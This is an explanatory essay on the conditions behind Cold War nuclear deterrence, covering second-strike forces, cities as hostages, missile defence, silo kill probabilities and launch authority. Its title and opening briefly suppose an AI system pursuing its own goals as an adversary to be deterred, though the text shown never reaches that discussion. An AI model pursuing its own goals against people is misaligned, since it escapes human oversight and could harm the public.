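# The conditions that made Cold War nuclear deterrence stable, and which of them fail against small groups and AI systems

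## What nuclear deterrence required, and what "stable" meant

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by making it expect to lose more than it gains. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other by threatening nuclear retaliation. By the late 1960s, each could destroy the other's cities within hours, neither had an effective defence, and neither attacked. Strategists, especially American ones, spent decades working out what this restraint depended on: the weapons each side had, the kind of rival it faced, and how much each knew about the other. Their answers matter for deterring other kinds of adversary, because a terrorist group, or an AI system that pursues its own goals, may not meet conditions that both countries met.

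### From 1945 to 1991

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 and kept its nuclear monopoly until the first Soviet test in 1949. The monopoly did not end Soviet hopes of superiority, according to Military History Online. In the 1950s official American policy was "massive retaliation", a threat to answer unspecified Soviet aggression with the whole atomic arsenal. A review that President Kennedy ordered in 1961 found this threat neither credible nor morally satisfying, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*.

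Early American and Soviet war plans relied heavily on pre-emption, which meant striking first once the other side seemed about to attack. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, dates options for retaliating after an attack to the late 1950s for the United States, while it was developing submarine-launched missiles, and to the early 1970s for the Soviet Union. The crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962 took place between those dates.

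The United States began deploying missiles with several separately aimed warheads (MIRVs) in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974. In 1972 the two signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences, and an interim agreement that capped the number of missile launchers but did not limit MIRVs. The world's stock of warheads peaked at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). In July 1991 the two countries signed START I, the first treaty to make deep cuts in long-range warheads as well as in the missiles and bombers that carry them. The Soviet Union dissolved that December.

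### What the bomb changed

Bernard Brodie, a naval theorist at Yale, gave up studying sea power within days of Hiroshima and started a book about the bomb, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*. In the book's best-known passage, from the essay *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) wrote that the military had so far existed mainly to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

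Brodie was answering the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor had no retaliation to fear. An aggressor that feared retaliation would know that even if it won, it would suffer far worse destruction than Germany had just suffered in defeat, and no victory was worth that. He concluded that the first step in any American security programme was to guarantee that the country could retaliate in kind. He still thought war was possible, because a state that could use the bomb without fear of retaliation would find aggression more tempting than before.

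The political scientist Robert Powell later described the change as a separation of punishment from defence. Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so an army that won on the battlefield also protected its own population. With nuclear weapons, a country could lose every battle and still destroy the winner's cities. Brodie had already seen that an inferior air force can usually get some bombers through if it accepts heavy losses, and that a few aircraft with atomic bombs can destroy a city. This reasoning led to the claim, now called the nuclear revolution thesis, that war between great powers with secure arsenals had become irrational.

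### First strikes, second strikes and their targets

A first strike is a nuclear attack made before the other side has used its weapons, usually to destroy them. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb such an attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Deterrence depends very little on the size of an arsenal in peacetime. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that the American capacity to retaliate after being hit is what deters a Soviet attack, and that any sensible first strike would aim at that capacity. Most later discussion of the subject starts from this work.

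Countervalue targeting aims at what the adversary values, above all its cities and industry, while counterforce targeting aims at its weapons, bases and command posts. The US Air Force preferred counterforce from early on. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in a February 1954 speech, Air Force chief of staff General Nathan Twining contrasted "the depopulation of a nation" with "the disarming of a nation" as routes to victory. Counterforce targeting is in one sense more humane, but it encourages both sides to strike first. A weapon that can disarm an opponent is worth most before the opponent has fired, so its owner has a reason to go first and the opponent has a reason to go sooner still. A weapon too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city offers no such advantage. Schelling therefore concluded that an agreement against surprise attack should protect the weapons most destructive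 to people.

Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. It is easy to confuse with a policy of seeking that condition or of aiming only at cities. Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the logic of mutual vulnerability in a 1961 book on arms control. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) points out that the name MAD came later, and that people used it both to popularise the idea and to attack it.

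### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

A balance of terror can exist without being stable. Schelling illustrated this with the Western gunfight. The two men are balanced in that either can kill the other, but whoever shoots first lives, and he can truthfully plead that "He was about to kill me in self-defense". If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by shooting first or have much reason to fear that the other would.

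Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears war is near. Arms-race stability means that, in the years between crises, neither side has a strong incentive to build more or better weapons in competition with the other. Acton treats them as one phenomenon on two timescales, since in both a state is responding to the fear that its forces might not survive. Over hours or days, it may put those forces on alert, as the United States did in August 1978 when it dispersed bombers after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. Over months, it may move existing weapons, as the Soviet Union did when Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly because he had learned that Washington had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis. Over years, it builds submarines and mobile launchers.

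Cutting weapons can make deterrence less stable in this sense, as a calculation by Schelling shows. Suppose that 100 surviving missiles are enough to deter, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. An attacker facing 200 missiles can reduce them to about 100 by firing one at each, or 200 in all. Against 400 it must fire two at each, or 800, and against 800 it must fire three at each, or 2,400. The attacker needs as many missiles as the defender in the first case and three times as many in the last, so a treaty cutting both sides from 800 missiles to 200 would make a disarming strike easier. Schelling called the calculation greatly simplified, and its assumption of one warhead per missile was soon out of date. With three warheads each, 800 missiles can deliver the 2,400 shots, so the attacker no longer needs more missiles than the defender.

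Critics, including Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter in 1988, have long objected that countries do not go to war because of the properties of their missiles. As a statement about the usual causes of war, this is hard to dispute. Acton accepts it and replies that nobody had claimed otherwise. The theory concerns whether fear of being hit first makes a crisis worse once politics has produced one. Acton does concede that Cold War analysts modelled silo hardness and missile accuracy and neglected panic and bad advice because they could quantify only the first two.

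The word was also useful in negotiation. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, American officials in the START talks applied "destabilising" mainly to heavy land-based missiles. The Soviet Union relied more on land-based missiles, which by a US estimate for 1980 carried 75 percent of its strategic warheads and 24 percent of America's. Soviet negotiators preferred to talk about accurate new American weapons and missile defences. The theorists did not always put stability first either. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes a memo Schelling sent Kennedy during the 1961 Berlin crisis, which recommended using nuclear weapons, if at all, to raise the shared risk of general war until Moscow backed down.

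### The conditions in one formula

Glaser (2011), in *Deterrence of Cyber Attacks and U.S. National Security*, breaks an attacker's calculation into the benefit of attacking, the probability of obtaining it, the cost the defender would impose, and the probability, in the attacker's eyes, that the defender would impose it. For nuclear deterrence it helps to split that last probability into three. A threat then deters an attack when

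G < s × a × r × H

Here G is the gain the attacker expects, already discounted for the chance that the attack fails. On the other side, s is the chance that the victim's retaliatory forces survive and get through, a the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, r the chance that it then carries out the threat, and H the harm that retaliation would do to things the attacker values. Take a gain of 100 in arbitrary units and vary the rest:

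| Case | s | a | r | H | Expected harm | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacker | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 285 | Yes |
| Doubtful attacker | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 90 | No |
| Unknown attacker | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 0 | No |
| Unknown attacker, ten times the harm | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 10,000 | 0 | No |

In the first case, half the retaliatory force is effectively lost and the victim is only slightly more likely than not to retaliate, yet the threat still deters by a comfortable margin. The harm is ten times the gain, so the product of the three chances need only exceed one in ten. This is why Brodie could say that retaliation did not have to be certain. In the last two rows, a zero makes the whole product zero, and adding warheads cannot change that. The result is the same whether the forces cannot survive, nobody believes the victim would fire, or the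 attacker has nothing that retaliation could reach.

All these quantities are the attacker's estimates. Suppose the true value of s is 0.5, but the attacker's intelligence service misleads it into believing the value is 0.1. The attacker expects harm of 57, so it attacks and suffers the retaliation it had dismissed. Conversely, a weak force deters for as long as the attacker believes it is strong. Brodie wrote, "The prediction is more important than the fact." Strategists call a threat credible when the adversary believes it will be carried out, and Glaser notes that credibility depends on ability as well as will. Few people doubted American ability during the Cold War. The worry was about r, especially when the United States was promising to run the risk for an ally.

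The formula is too simple to calculate real risks. Multiplying the chances is valid only if each is conditional on the ones before it, so r is the chance of retaliating given that forces have survived and the attacker is known. Leaders facing the loss of their country may not weigh expected gains and losses at all. The formula also leaves out accidents and unauthorised launches, whose prevention the political scientist Scott Sagan counts among the requirements of stable deterrence. Defence in the ordinary sense enters only through G, because a defender who makes an attack likely to fail lowers the attacker's expected gain. Glaser and others call this deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment.

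### The promise inside the threat

The formula also assumes that an adversary who holds back will be left alone. If that is false, deterrence can fail even when every other term is as it should be. Schelling insisted in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the harm has to depend on what the victim does, so a threat works only with a matching assurance, which may be unspoken. In his example from *The Art of Commitment*, "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it also conveys "And if you stop I won't." Schelling had seen this fail at home, where a vague warning of a parent's anger lost all its force once another child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already."

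The assurance can go into the arithmetic. Let p be the chance, as the adversary sees it, that the other side will strike even if it holds back, and L the loss it would then suffer. Restraint now has an expected cost of its own, and the condition becomes

G + p × L < s × a × r × H

For the known attacker, attacking brings a gain of 100 and expected harm of 285, a net loss of 185. If being struck anyway would mean a loss of 1,000, restraint becomes the worse choice once p, the chance the adversary sees of being struck even if it holds back, rises above 18.5 percent. This can happen while the retaliatory forces remain as safe as before and the threat remains as believable. It is another form of crisis instability, caused by the adversary's own expectation of war, and military planners still look for it. A report for US Strategic Command by the research firm NSI (2021) lists an adversary's unfavourable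 view of the consequences of restraint among the sources of threats to be deterred.

Reassuring an opponent is easier in deterrence than in what Schelling named compellence, the use of threats to make someone do something. A state that demands a withdrawal has to persuade its opponent that no second demand will follow, while a state that only wants its opponent to stay put shows its good faith every day it does not attack. It can also reduce the opponent's fear by leaving the opponent's deterrent alone. Schelling even suggested that the United States should not want to be the only country with missile submarines that nobody could find, because a Soviet leadership confident that its own forces would survive would have one less reason to use them first.

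## Cities and territory as hostages

Each Cold War rival stood to lose above all its cities in a retaliatory strike. Schelling called a stable balance of terror "a massive and modern version of an ancient institution: the exchange of hostages." Rulers once backed a promise to a distrustful partner by handing over people whom the partner could kill if they broke it. Missiles made the handover unnecessary, because each side could kill the other's people at home from thousands of miles away. Schelling thought that rivals with no court to enforce their agreements might have no way to strike a bargain except by exchanging hostages.

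Cities worked as hostages because nobody could move them. A government can hide a submarine, bury a missile or keep a bomber in the air, but it can do none of this with Chicago, Schelling's example. Factories were not much easier to protect. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, described Soviet population and industry as increasingly concentrated, despite reports that the country was dispersing its industry. Some new plants were so large that they became new targets.

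People can at least take shelter or leave. A 1977 Defense Department estimate, cited in *The Effects of Nuclear War*, put American deaths in a large Soviet attack at 155 to 165 million without civil defence, and at 110 to 145 million if people used existing shelters near their homes. Evacuation could save more, but as Schelling noted, nobody can stay away from home forever, and an attacker could spread its strikes over time. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* reports that a Pentagon contractor argued in 1979 that if the aim was to kill people, American planners would have to find and target the evacuees.

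Evacuating cities in a crisis would also be alarming, because it removes the hostages a rival holds and may lead that rival to conclude that an attack is coming. Schelling did not think this settled the case against civil defence, which might also matter in a limited war or after mischief by a third country.

### How much destruction was enough

Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, needed a way to decide how many weapons to buy. In the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), a draft memorandum to President Johnson, he recommended $27.3 billion of strategic programmes for fiscal years 1967 to 1971, compared with the $50.5 billion the armed services had proposed. He called the second-strike capability he wanted "assured destruction", and measured it by whether it could do unacceptable damage to any aggressor. He added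 that nobody could say precisely how much damage would be unacceptable, and that nobody needed to.

McNamara's department settled on killing 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their book, two of his former analysts, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, later called this McNamara's judgement, which the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted.

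McNamara gave Congress a table showing what different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do if they reached Soviet cities. The version below, which the Natural Resources Defense Council reprints, dates from the mid-1960s and assumes that few people had fallout shelters. The last column is calculated from the others by division.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths per added warhead |
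|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 37,500 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 22,500 |

The curve flattens because an attacker hits the biggest cities first. Each later warhead hits a smaller city, and beyond about 850 warheads the targets are towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Industry was even more concentrated than population, so the first 100 warheads destroy half of it and the last 800 add only three percentage points. Larger warheads also bring diminishing returns, because the area that blast destroys grows with the two-thirds power of the yield. A one-megaton warhead flattens only about 4.6 times as much ground as a 100-kiloton one.

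McNamara used the equivalent of 400 one-megaton warheads as his planning standard, which on this table exceeds both halves of the criterion. That figure is misleadingly precise. By 1968 his department's estimate for the first 100 warheads had risen to 37 million dead, or 15 percent of the population. The Natural Resources Defense Council later calculated that 51 warheads of 475 kilotons would be enough to threaten a quarter of Russia's 1999 population, because it counted everyone within nine kilometres of each explosion, the range at which one model predicts mass fires. The arithmetic also used no evidence about what Soviet leaders would find unbearable. The criterion gave McNamara a reason to stop buying missiles, but it does much less to explain why a Soviet leader would hold back, since the fear of losing ten cities might have been enough.

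### Why a shield for cities looked dangerous

If exposed cities guarantee each side's restraint, a government that protects its own cities weakens the guarantee. Suppose, as an illustration, that each side has 1,000 warheads and one side builds a defence that can stop 200. Against a full attack the defence is nearly useless, since 800 warheads still arrive. But if that side strikes first and destroys 850 of the enemy's warheads, only 150 are left to retaliate, and the defence can stop them all. A defence too weak to stop a full attack may therefore still protect a country that strikes first, so the other side has to consider whether it is being built for that purpose.

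McNamara's own estimates had this shape. In the 1965 memorandum he compared several programmes for limiting American deaths in a war in 1975:

| American programme | Cost, 1966–75 | Deaths if the Soviet Union strikes first | Deaths if the United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved civil defence only | $1.4 billion | 130–135 million | 95–105 million |
| Full fallout shelters | $3.6 billion | 110–115 million | 80–85 million |
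| Missile defence of 47 cities, with other measures | $35.7 billion | 50–80 million | 20–30 million |
| Similar defence after a large Soviet response | $32.3 billion | 75–100 million | 25–40 million |

Shelters were by far the cheapest way to save lives. The missile defence saved many more, and worked best if the United States had fired first. The last row shows the case in which the Soviet Union responds by adding missiles that carry decoys and by defending 25 of its own cities. The United States would then have to spend another $11.7 billion to keep its ability to retaliate, so it would pay more in total and lose more people.

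Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who led a year-long Pentagon study of the question in the early 1960s, had also concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any investment in limiting damage by spending less on a larger attack (Kent 2008, *Thinking About America's Defense*). The United States responded in this way when the roles were reversed. In 1966, as the Soviet Union built a missile defence around Moscow, McNamara recommended new submarine missiles with several warheads each, and devices to help American missiles get through (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*).

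Some kinds of defence were still compatible with this reasoning. Schelling had pointed out that a system giving Chicago an even chance of survival was discouraging, while one that saved a large part of the retaliatory force could make an attack too damaging to the attacker to be worth launching. Defending missiles preserves the threat of retaliation and leaves the defender's own cities exposed as hostages. McNamara also thought a light defence might protect American cities against the few missiles China could build in the 1970s.

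The Soviet government at first resisted limits on missile defence. When Johnson and McNamara pressed for them at a summit in June 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin answered, by McNamara's account, that defence was moral and offence immoral. Moscow accepted limits five years later in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972, which forbade either country to build a defence of its national territory or lay the base for one. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of land-based missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, and shut the site down in 1976 after a few months of full operation. The treaty also banned the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air or in space, which might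 have been expanded to cover the whole country.

Cities in both countries stayed exposed for the next thirty years, but the arms race continued. The United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had removed the need to overwhelm a large defence, so fear of the other side's defences cannot have been their only motive.

### Objections to the exchange

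Many people thought it wrong to threaten the hostages with death, even if the policy worked, because they had done nothing to deserve it. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared the policy to making drivers careful by tying babies to the bumpers of their cars. Fewer people might die on the roads, but it would still be a terrible thing to do to the babies. Defenders of deterrence could reply that the threat existed so that nobody would have to carry it out. That reply depends on the threat working, and it doesn't address Ramsey's objection to the threat itself.

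Counterforce targeting, which aims at an enemy's nuclear forces instead of its cities, could still kill millions of people, so it does not fully meet the moral objection. The Natural Resources Defense Council simulated an attack on Russia's nuclear forces with about 1,300 American warheads. It estimated 11 to 17 million casualties, most of them deaths, because many of the targets were near towns.

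American war plans aimed largely at military targets. *335 Million Dead* (2019), published by the National Security Archive, describes an option in the early Single Integrated Operational Plan, the combined American plan for nuclear war. If warned of a Soviet attack, American forces would strike first at about 1,000 installations connected with delivering nuclear weapons. Even the smaller version of this mainly counterforce attack would have hit 199 Soviet cities and killed or injured 37 percent of the Soviet population. Nobody had designed the attack to meet a standard of sufficient destruction. Kent, who thought up the integrated plan in 1960, won approval for it by presenting it purely as the best use of the available weapons and treating whether the damage was adequate as a separate question.

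"Assured destruction" was a standard for deciding how large American forces should be, and it poorly describes what they would have done in a war. The difference between that standard and the war plans does little to weaken Schelling's argument, which depends on Soviet leaders believing that their cities would not survive a war, whatever the Americans were aiming at.

Soviet leaders may have cared more about the Communist Party's hold on power than about their population. If so, by threatening cities the United States was holding the wrong hostages. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, and its government had come out of the war stronger. The deep shelters Soviet leaders had built for themselves also seemed to suggest that their own survival in power came first. In July 1980 President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which called for more flexible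 plans with greater weight on Soviet military forces, command posts and political leadership, because a threat should target whatever the decision makers valued most.

The evidence for this view of Soviet leaders was thin. The American government had bunkers for its leaders too, and the Soviet party ruled through cities and factories, so it would have had little left to rule if they were destroyed. Targeting leaders may also kill the only people who could order a ceasefire, and a force able to destroy command posts quickly looks much like one meant for a first strike. The directive still held Soviet industry hostage, but it added the regime as a target and so relied more heavily on the leaders' wish to survive.

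### The end of the treaty and Golden Dome

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against small missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. The United States then placed interceptors in Alaska and California, but too few to threaten Russia's deterrent.

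Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025 under the name "Iron Dome for America", is meant to protect the whole country against missiles of every kind, including those of Russia and China. Trump said in May 2025 that it would cost $175 billion and take three years, and the general in charge has since raised the figure to $185 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that building a system broadly like the one in the order and running it for 20 years would cost about $1.2 trillion. That system would have several thousand satellites, but Russia or China could still overwhelm it and get some missiles through, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

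Much of the expense comes from putting interceptors in orbit. They circle the Earth, so at any moment only a few are close enough to hit a missile during the minutes when its engines are burning. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, cites an American Physical Society estimate that stopping a single modern solid-fuelled missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors. An attacker can add missiles for far less, and Kent found the same cost advantage sixty years ago.

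In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) see no prospect of a defence against a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. They write that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over some seven decades without showing that any system could stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a real nuclear attack. Golden Dome's details were still largely secret in October 2026, but its managers had said that it would begin with the narrower tasks of stopping a missile strike on American leaders and an attack by a newer missile power such as North Korea.

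By Schelling's test, protecting leaders is less worrying than protecting cities, because it helps guarantee that somebody can order retaliation and leaves the cities exposed. Russian and Chinese planners may not be reassured, since an interceptor in orbit can defend Chicago as readily as a command post. Lamb and Grego also list the smaller attacks that some experts want a limited system to stop, including a "ragged retaliation", the attack an enemy could still launch after an American first strike had destroyed most of its missiles.

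## Forces that could survive a first strike

In the late 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the Air Force-funded RAND Corporation, feared that the United States might manage only a ragged retaliation after a Soviet surprise attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence was "not automatic", and that at some moments in the 1960s the United States might be unable to deter an attack at all. Most politicians and commentators of the time assumed that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, credit Wohlstetter and his colleagues with drawing the practical distinction between first-strike and second-strike capability.

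Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depended on how many American bombs would reach their targets after a Soviet attack, not on how many America owned. He was answering the journalist Richard Rovere, who had illustrated the common view with an example in which the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere thought that only a madman would attack even then. But the Soviet Union could fire a thousand missiles at each bomber. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the crater, each would have only about one chance in a million of surviving. That figure holds even if a single missile has only a 1.4 percent chance of destroying its target. The few bombers already in the air would have to get past alerted defences, and Wohlstetter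 expected them to do far less damage than the Soviet Union had suffered, and recovered from, in the Second World War.

### The six hurdles

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear. It has to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without disastrous accidents or false alarms. It has to survive the enemy's attack. Someone has to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons then have to reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission, get past the enemy's fighters and missile defences, and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation.

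Wohlstetter wrote that "a system must get over all six" hurdles, which is difficult because the chances of clearing each one multiply. A bomber with an 80 percent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles has only a 33 percent chance of clearing them all. An enemy can also study a force for years and concentrate on the hurdle it is least likely to clear.

Money spent on clearing one hurdle can't be spent on the others. Spreading bombers over more bases makes them harder to destroy, but each new base costs the defender more than an extra missile costs the attacker. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and that a single $16 million missile might destroy it on the ground. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the defender spent at least ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spent.

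Civil defence could increase the number of weapons needed to retaliate. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons, landing on average two miles off target, would destroy half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000. Strong blast shelters would raise the number to about 60, and shelters deep in rock might raise it to more than a thousand. The Soviet Union never gave most of its people such shelters, so in practice overcoming civil defence mattered less than surviving the first strike.

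### The chance of destroying a silo

From the early 1960s the United States put most of its land-based missiles in silos, underground concrete tubes that could withstand all but a very close explosion. How many would survive an attack depends mainly on two distances. The lethal radius (LR) is the greatest distance from which an explosion can still destroy the silo. The circular error probable (CEP) measures accuracy: half of all warheads land within this distance of the target. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, gives the standard formula for the chance K that one warhead destroys one silo:

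K = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, derives it by assuming that misses scatter around the target in a bell curve that is the same in every direction, and that a warhead destroys everything inside its lethal radius and nothing outside. Under the first assumption, half of warheads land more than one CEP from the target, one in 16 more than two, and one in 512 more than three.

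Suppose an attacker fires one warhead at each of 1,000 silos. If the lethal radius equals the circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the warheads are expected to land, each warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying its silo, and about 500 silos survive. Halving the CEP raises that chance to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent, and leaves about 63 silos. Doubling the explosive yield instead would leave about 333, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield.

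Some missiles fail to launch or break down in flight. If a fraction ρ of them work, each warhead's chance of destroying its silo falls to ρK. When n warheads from different missiles attack each silo independently, the share that survives is (1 − ρK)ⁿ. The table shows how many of the 1,000 silos survive:

| Warheads per silo | Reliability | LR equal to CEP | LR twice the CEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 500 | 63 |
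| 1 | 75% | 625 | 297 |
| 2 | 100% | 250 | 4 |
| 2 | 75% | 391 | 88 |

If an attacker aims one warhead at each of 1,000 silos and its missiles are 75 percent reliable, at least 250 silos survive, however accurate the missiles are. To destroy more, the attacker has to aim a second warhead at some of the silos.

*The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) applied this kind of calculation to the 1,000 American Minuteman silos. The most accurate Soviet warheads had a yield of about half a megaton, a lethal radius against these silos of roughly 300 metres and an estimated CEP of 250 metres. This gave a perfectly reliable warhead a 63 percent chance (K) of destroying a silo. Two such warheads had an 86 percent chance, the sort of figure that had alarmed Washington. At a more plausible 75 percent reliability, the chance for two warheads fell to 72 percent, which would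 leave about 280 missiles.

Bunn and Tsipis then added errors that the formula leaves out. If the attacker's maps place a whole missile field 20 metres too far south, every warhead aimed at it will tend to land 20 metres south of its target. Unlike random errors, a shared error, or bias, doesn't average out over 2,000 warheads. Biases under about 100 metres hardly matter against these silos, but nobody could rule out larger ones. The first explosion over a silo may also destroy the second warhead on its way in, which strategists call fratricide. Radiation can destroy it up to 800 metres away, and wind and debris remain dangerous for at least a minute. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half the silos.

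Wohlstetter had warned against taking comfort from uncertainty, because the attacker chooses the moment and knows its own missiles better than the victim does. Part of the disagreement comes from considering different targets. A missile aimed at one of a few dozen unprotected bomber bases could miss by a mile and still succeed, but an unexpected error of a few hundred metres would ruin an attack on hardened silos. The attacker could not discover that error in advance by rehearsing the attack.

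### Bombers, silos and submarines

Wohlstetter pointed out that American bombers in the 1950s spent about 4 percent of their time in the air, an average of 31 hours a month, and that some of those flights carried no bombs. Many Americans believed that a third of the bombers were in the air at any moment. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, relied more on getting aircraft off the ground quickly. By October 1957 its commander was placing up to a third of them on fifteen-minute alert, according to *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019). The alert worked well against Soviet bombers, which radar could detect hours away. It worked less well against intercontinental missiles, and badly against missiles from submarines near the coast. Most bombers also needed tankers or overseas bases to complete a mission, and the Soviet Union could hit the overseas bases with 50 to 100 times the explosive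 power it could deliver across an ocean.

A bomber's great advantage was that its crew could turn back. Under a procedure called "fail-safe", bombers that took off on a doubtful warning flew to a set point and went home unless they received an order to continue. A bomber whose radio failed during a false alarm would therefore go home. If the rule had been to continue unless recalled, a single crew that missed the recall order could have started a war.

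Missiles in silos did not need warning to survive. Minuteman used solid fuel, so it could stand ready to fire for long periods, and its silos were far enough apart that one warhead could not destroy two. But nobody could recall a missile, so leaders needed much better evidence of an attack before launching one. The silos were also fixed, so an enemy could map them, and missiles with several warheads made this weakness more serious. The Soviet SS-18 carried ten, so 200 of them could have aimed two warheads at every Minuteman silo. *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021) disputes what it describes as the usual conclusion of arms controllers, that the owner of vulnerable silos must "use them or lose them".

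A submarine gave the attacker no fixed point to aim at, so the silo formula did not apply. Wohlstetter expected the Polaris submarine, then in development, to be especially good at surviving an attack. He was less sure that its crew would receive the order to fire, or that its small missiles could carry enough decoys to get through Soviet defences. Submarine missiles were also less accurate, partly because a moving submarine's exact position and speed at launch were uncertain. In 1983 Bunn and Tsipis still reported that experts considered them too inaccurate to attack silos. By Schelling's reasoning about weapons that can hit only cities, this inaccuracy was reassuring. Later gains in accuracy would weaken that reassurance, and better tracking would make submarines less safe.

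The three kinds of force also protected one another through timing. An intercontinental missile took about half an hour to arrive, long enough for alert bombers to take off. To destroy the bombers on the ground, the Soviet Union would have needed submarine missiles fired from much closer. If it launched everything together, the submarine missiles would hit the bomber bases while the silos were still intact, and the president would have clear evidence of an attack and some minutes to launch the silo missiles. Timing everything to land together would give the bombers the full half hour to escape. Snyder writes that the United States in the end did nothing significant about its vulnerable silos, partly because losing them would not have meant losing the whole arsenal.

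### Command posts and the order to fire

All three forces had to receive an order, and the people and equipment that could send it were a much smaller target than the weapons. Attacking the Minuteman silos would have taken about 2,000 warheads, while a few dozen might have been enough for Washington and the main command posts. Wohlstetter thought the destruction of communication centres was a more important danger than jamming, and that the danger was greatest for submarines and airborne bombers, which depended on long-distance radio.

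In the formula for deterrence, losing the ability to give orders has the same effect as losing the missiles. Suppose the known attacker, who expected to gain 100 and suffer harm of 285, now believes there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone will be left to give the order to retaliate. The expected harm falls to 28.5, which is less than the gain, so the threat no longer deters even though half the missiles would still work.

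One remedy is to authorize commanders in advance to fire if they lose contact with their leaders. If commanders could fire in eight of ten cases where the leaders were dead or cut off, the chance of an order would rise from 10 percent to 82 percent, and the expected harm would rise to about 234. President Eisenhower gave some senior American commanders such authority in the late 1950s, and Kennedy and Johnson kept versions of it. The instructions were secret, which limited their value as a deterrent, because they could deter only an attacker who suspected that killing the president would not prevent retaliation.

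Delegation also increases the number of people who can start a nuclear war. Schelling observed that someone acting on delegated authority will not necessarily make the decision a president would have made after consulting others. An isolated commander might mistake a cut cable or a failed radio for the start of an attack. Wohlstetter warned that decentralised control, which some mobile and widely scattered weapons needed to survive, would bring accidents over a long peace. If an adversary knows about the delegation, these risks can raise p, its estimate of the chance that it will be struck even if it holds back. Governments could make submarines and silos safer from attack without adding these risks, but nobody found an equally good way to protect the person giving the launch order. The Soviet Union later built a partly automated system for passing on that order.

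### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A vulnerable force endangers its owner's rival as well as its owner. Schelling (1958) began *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling asked whether fear could build on itself this way between two rational opponents until a small danger became a large one.

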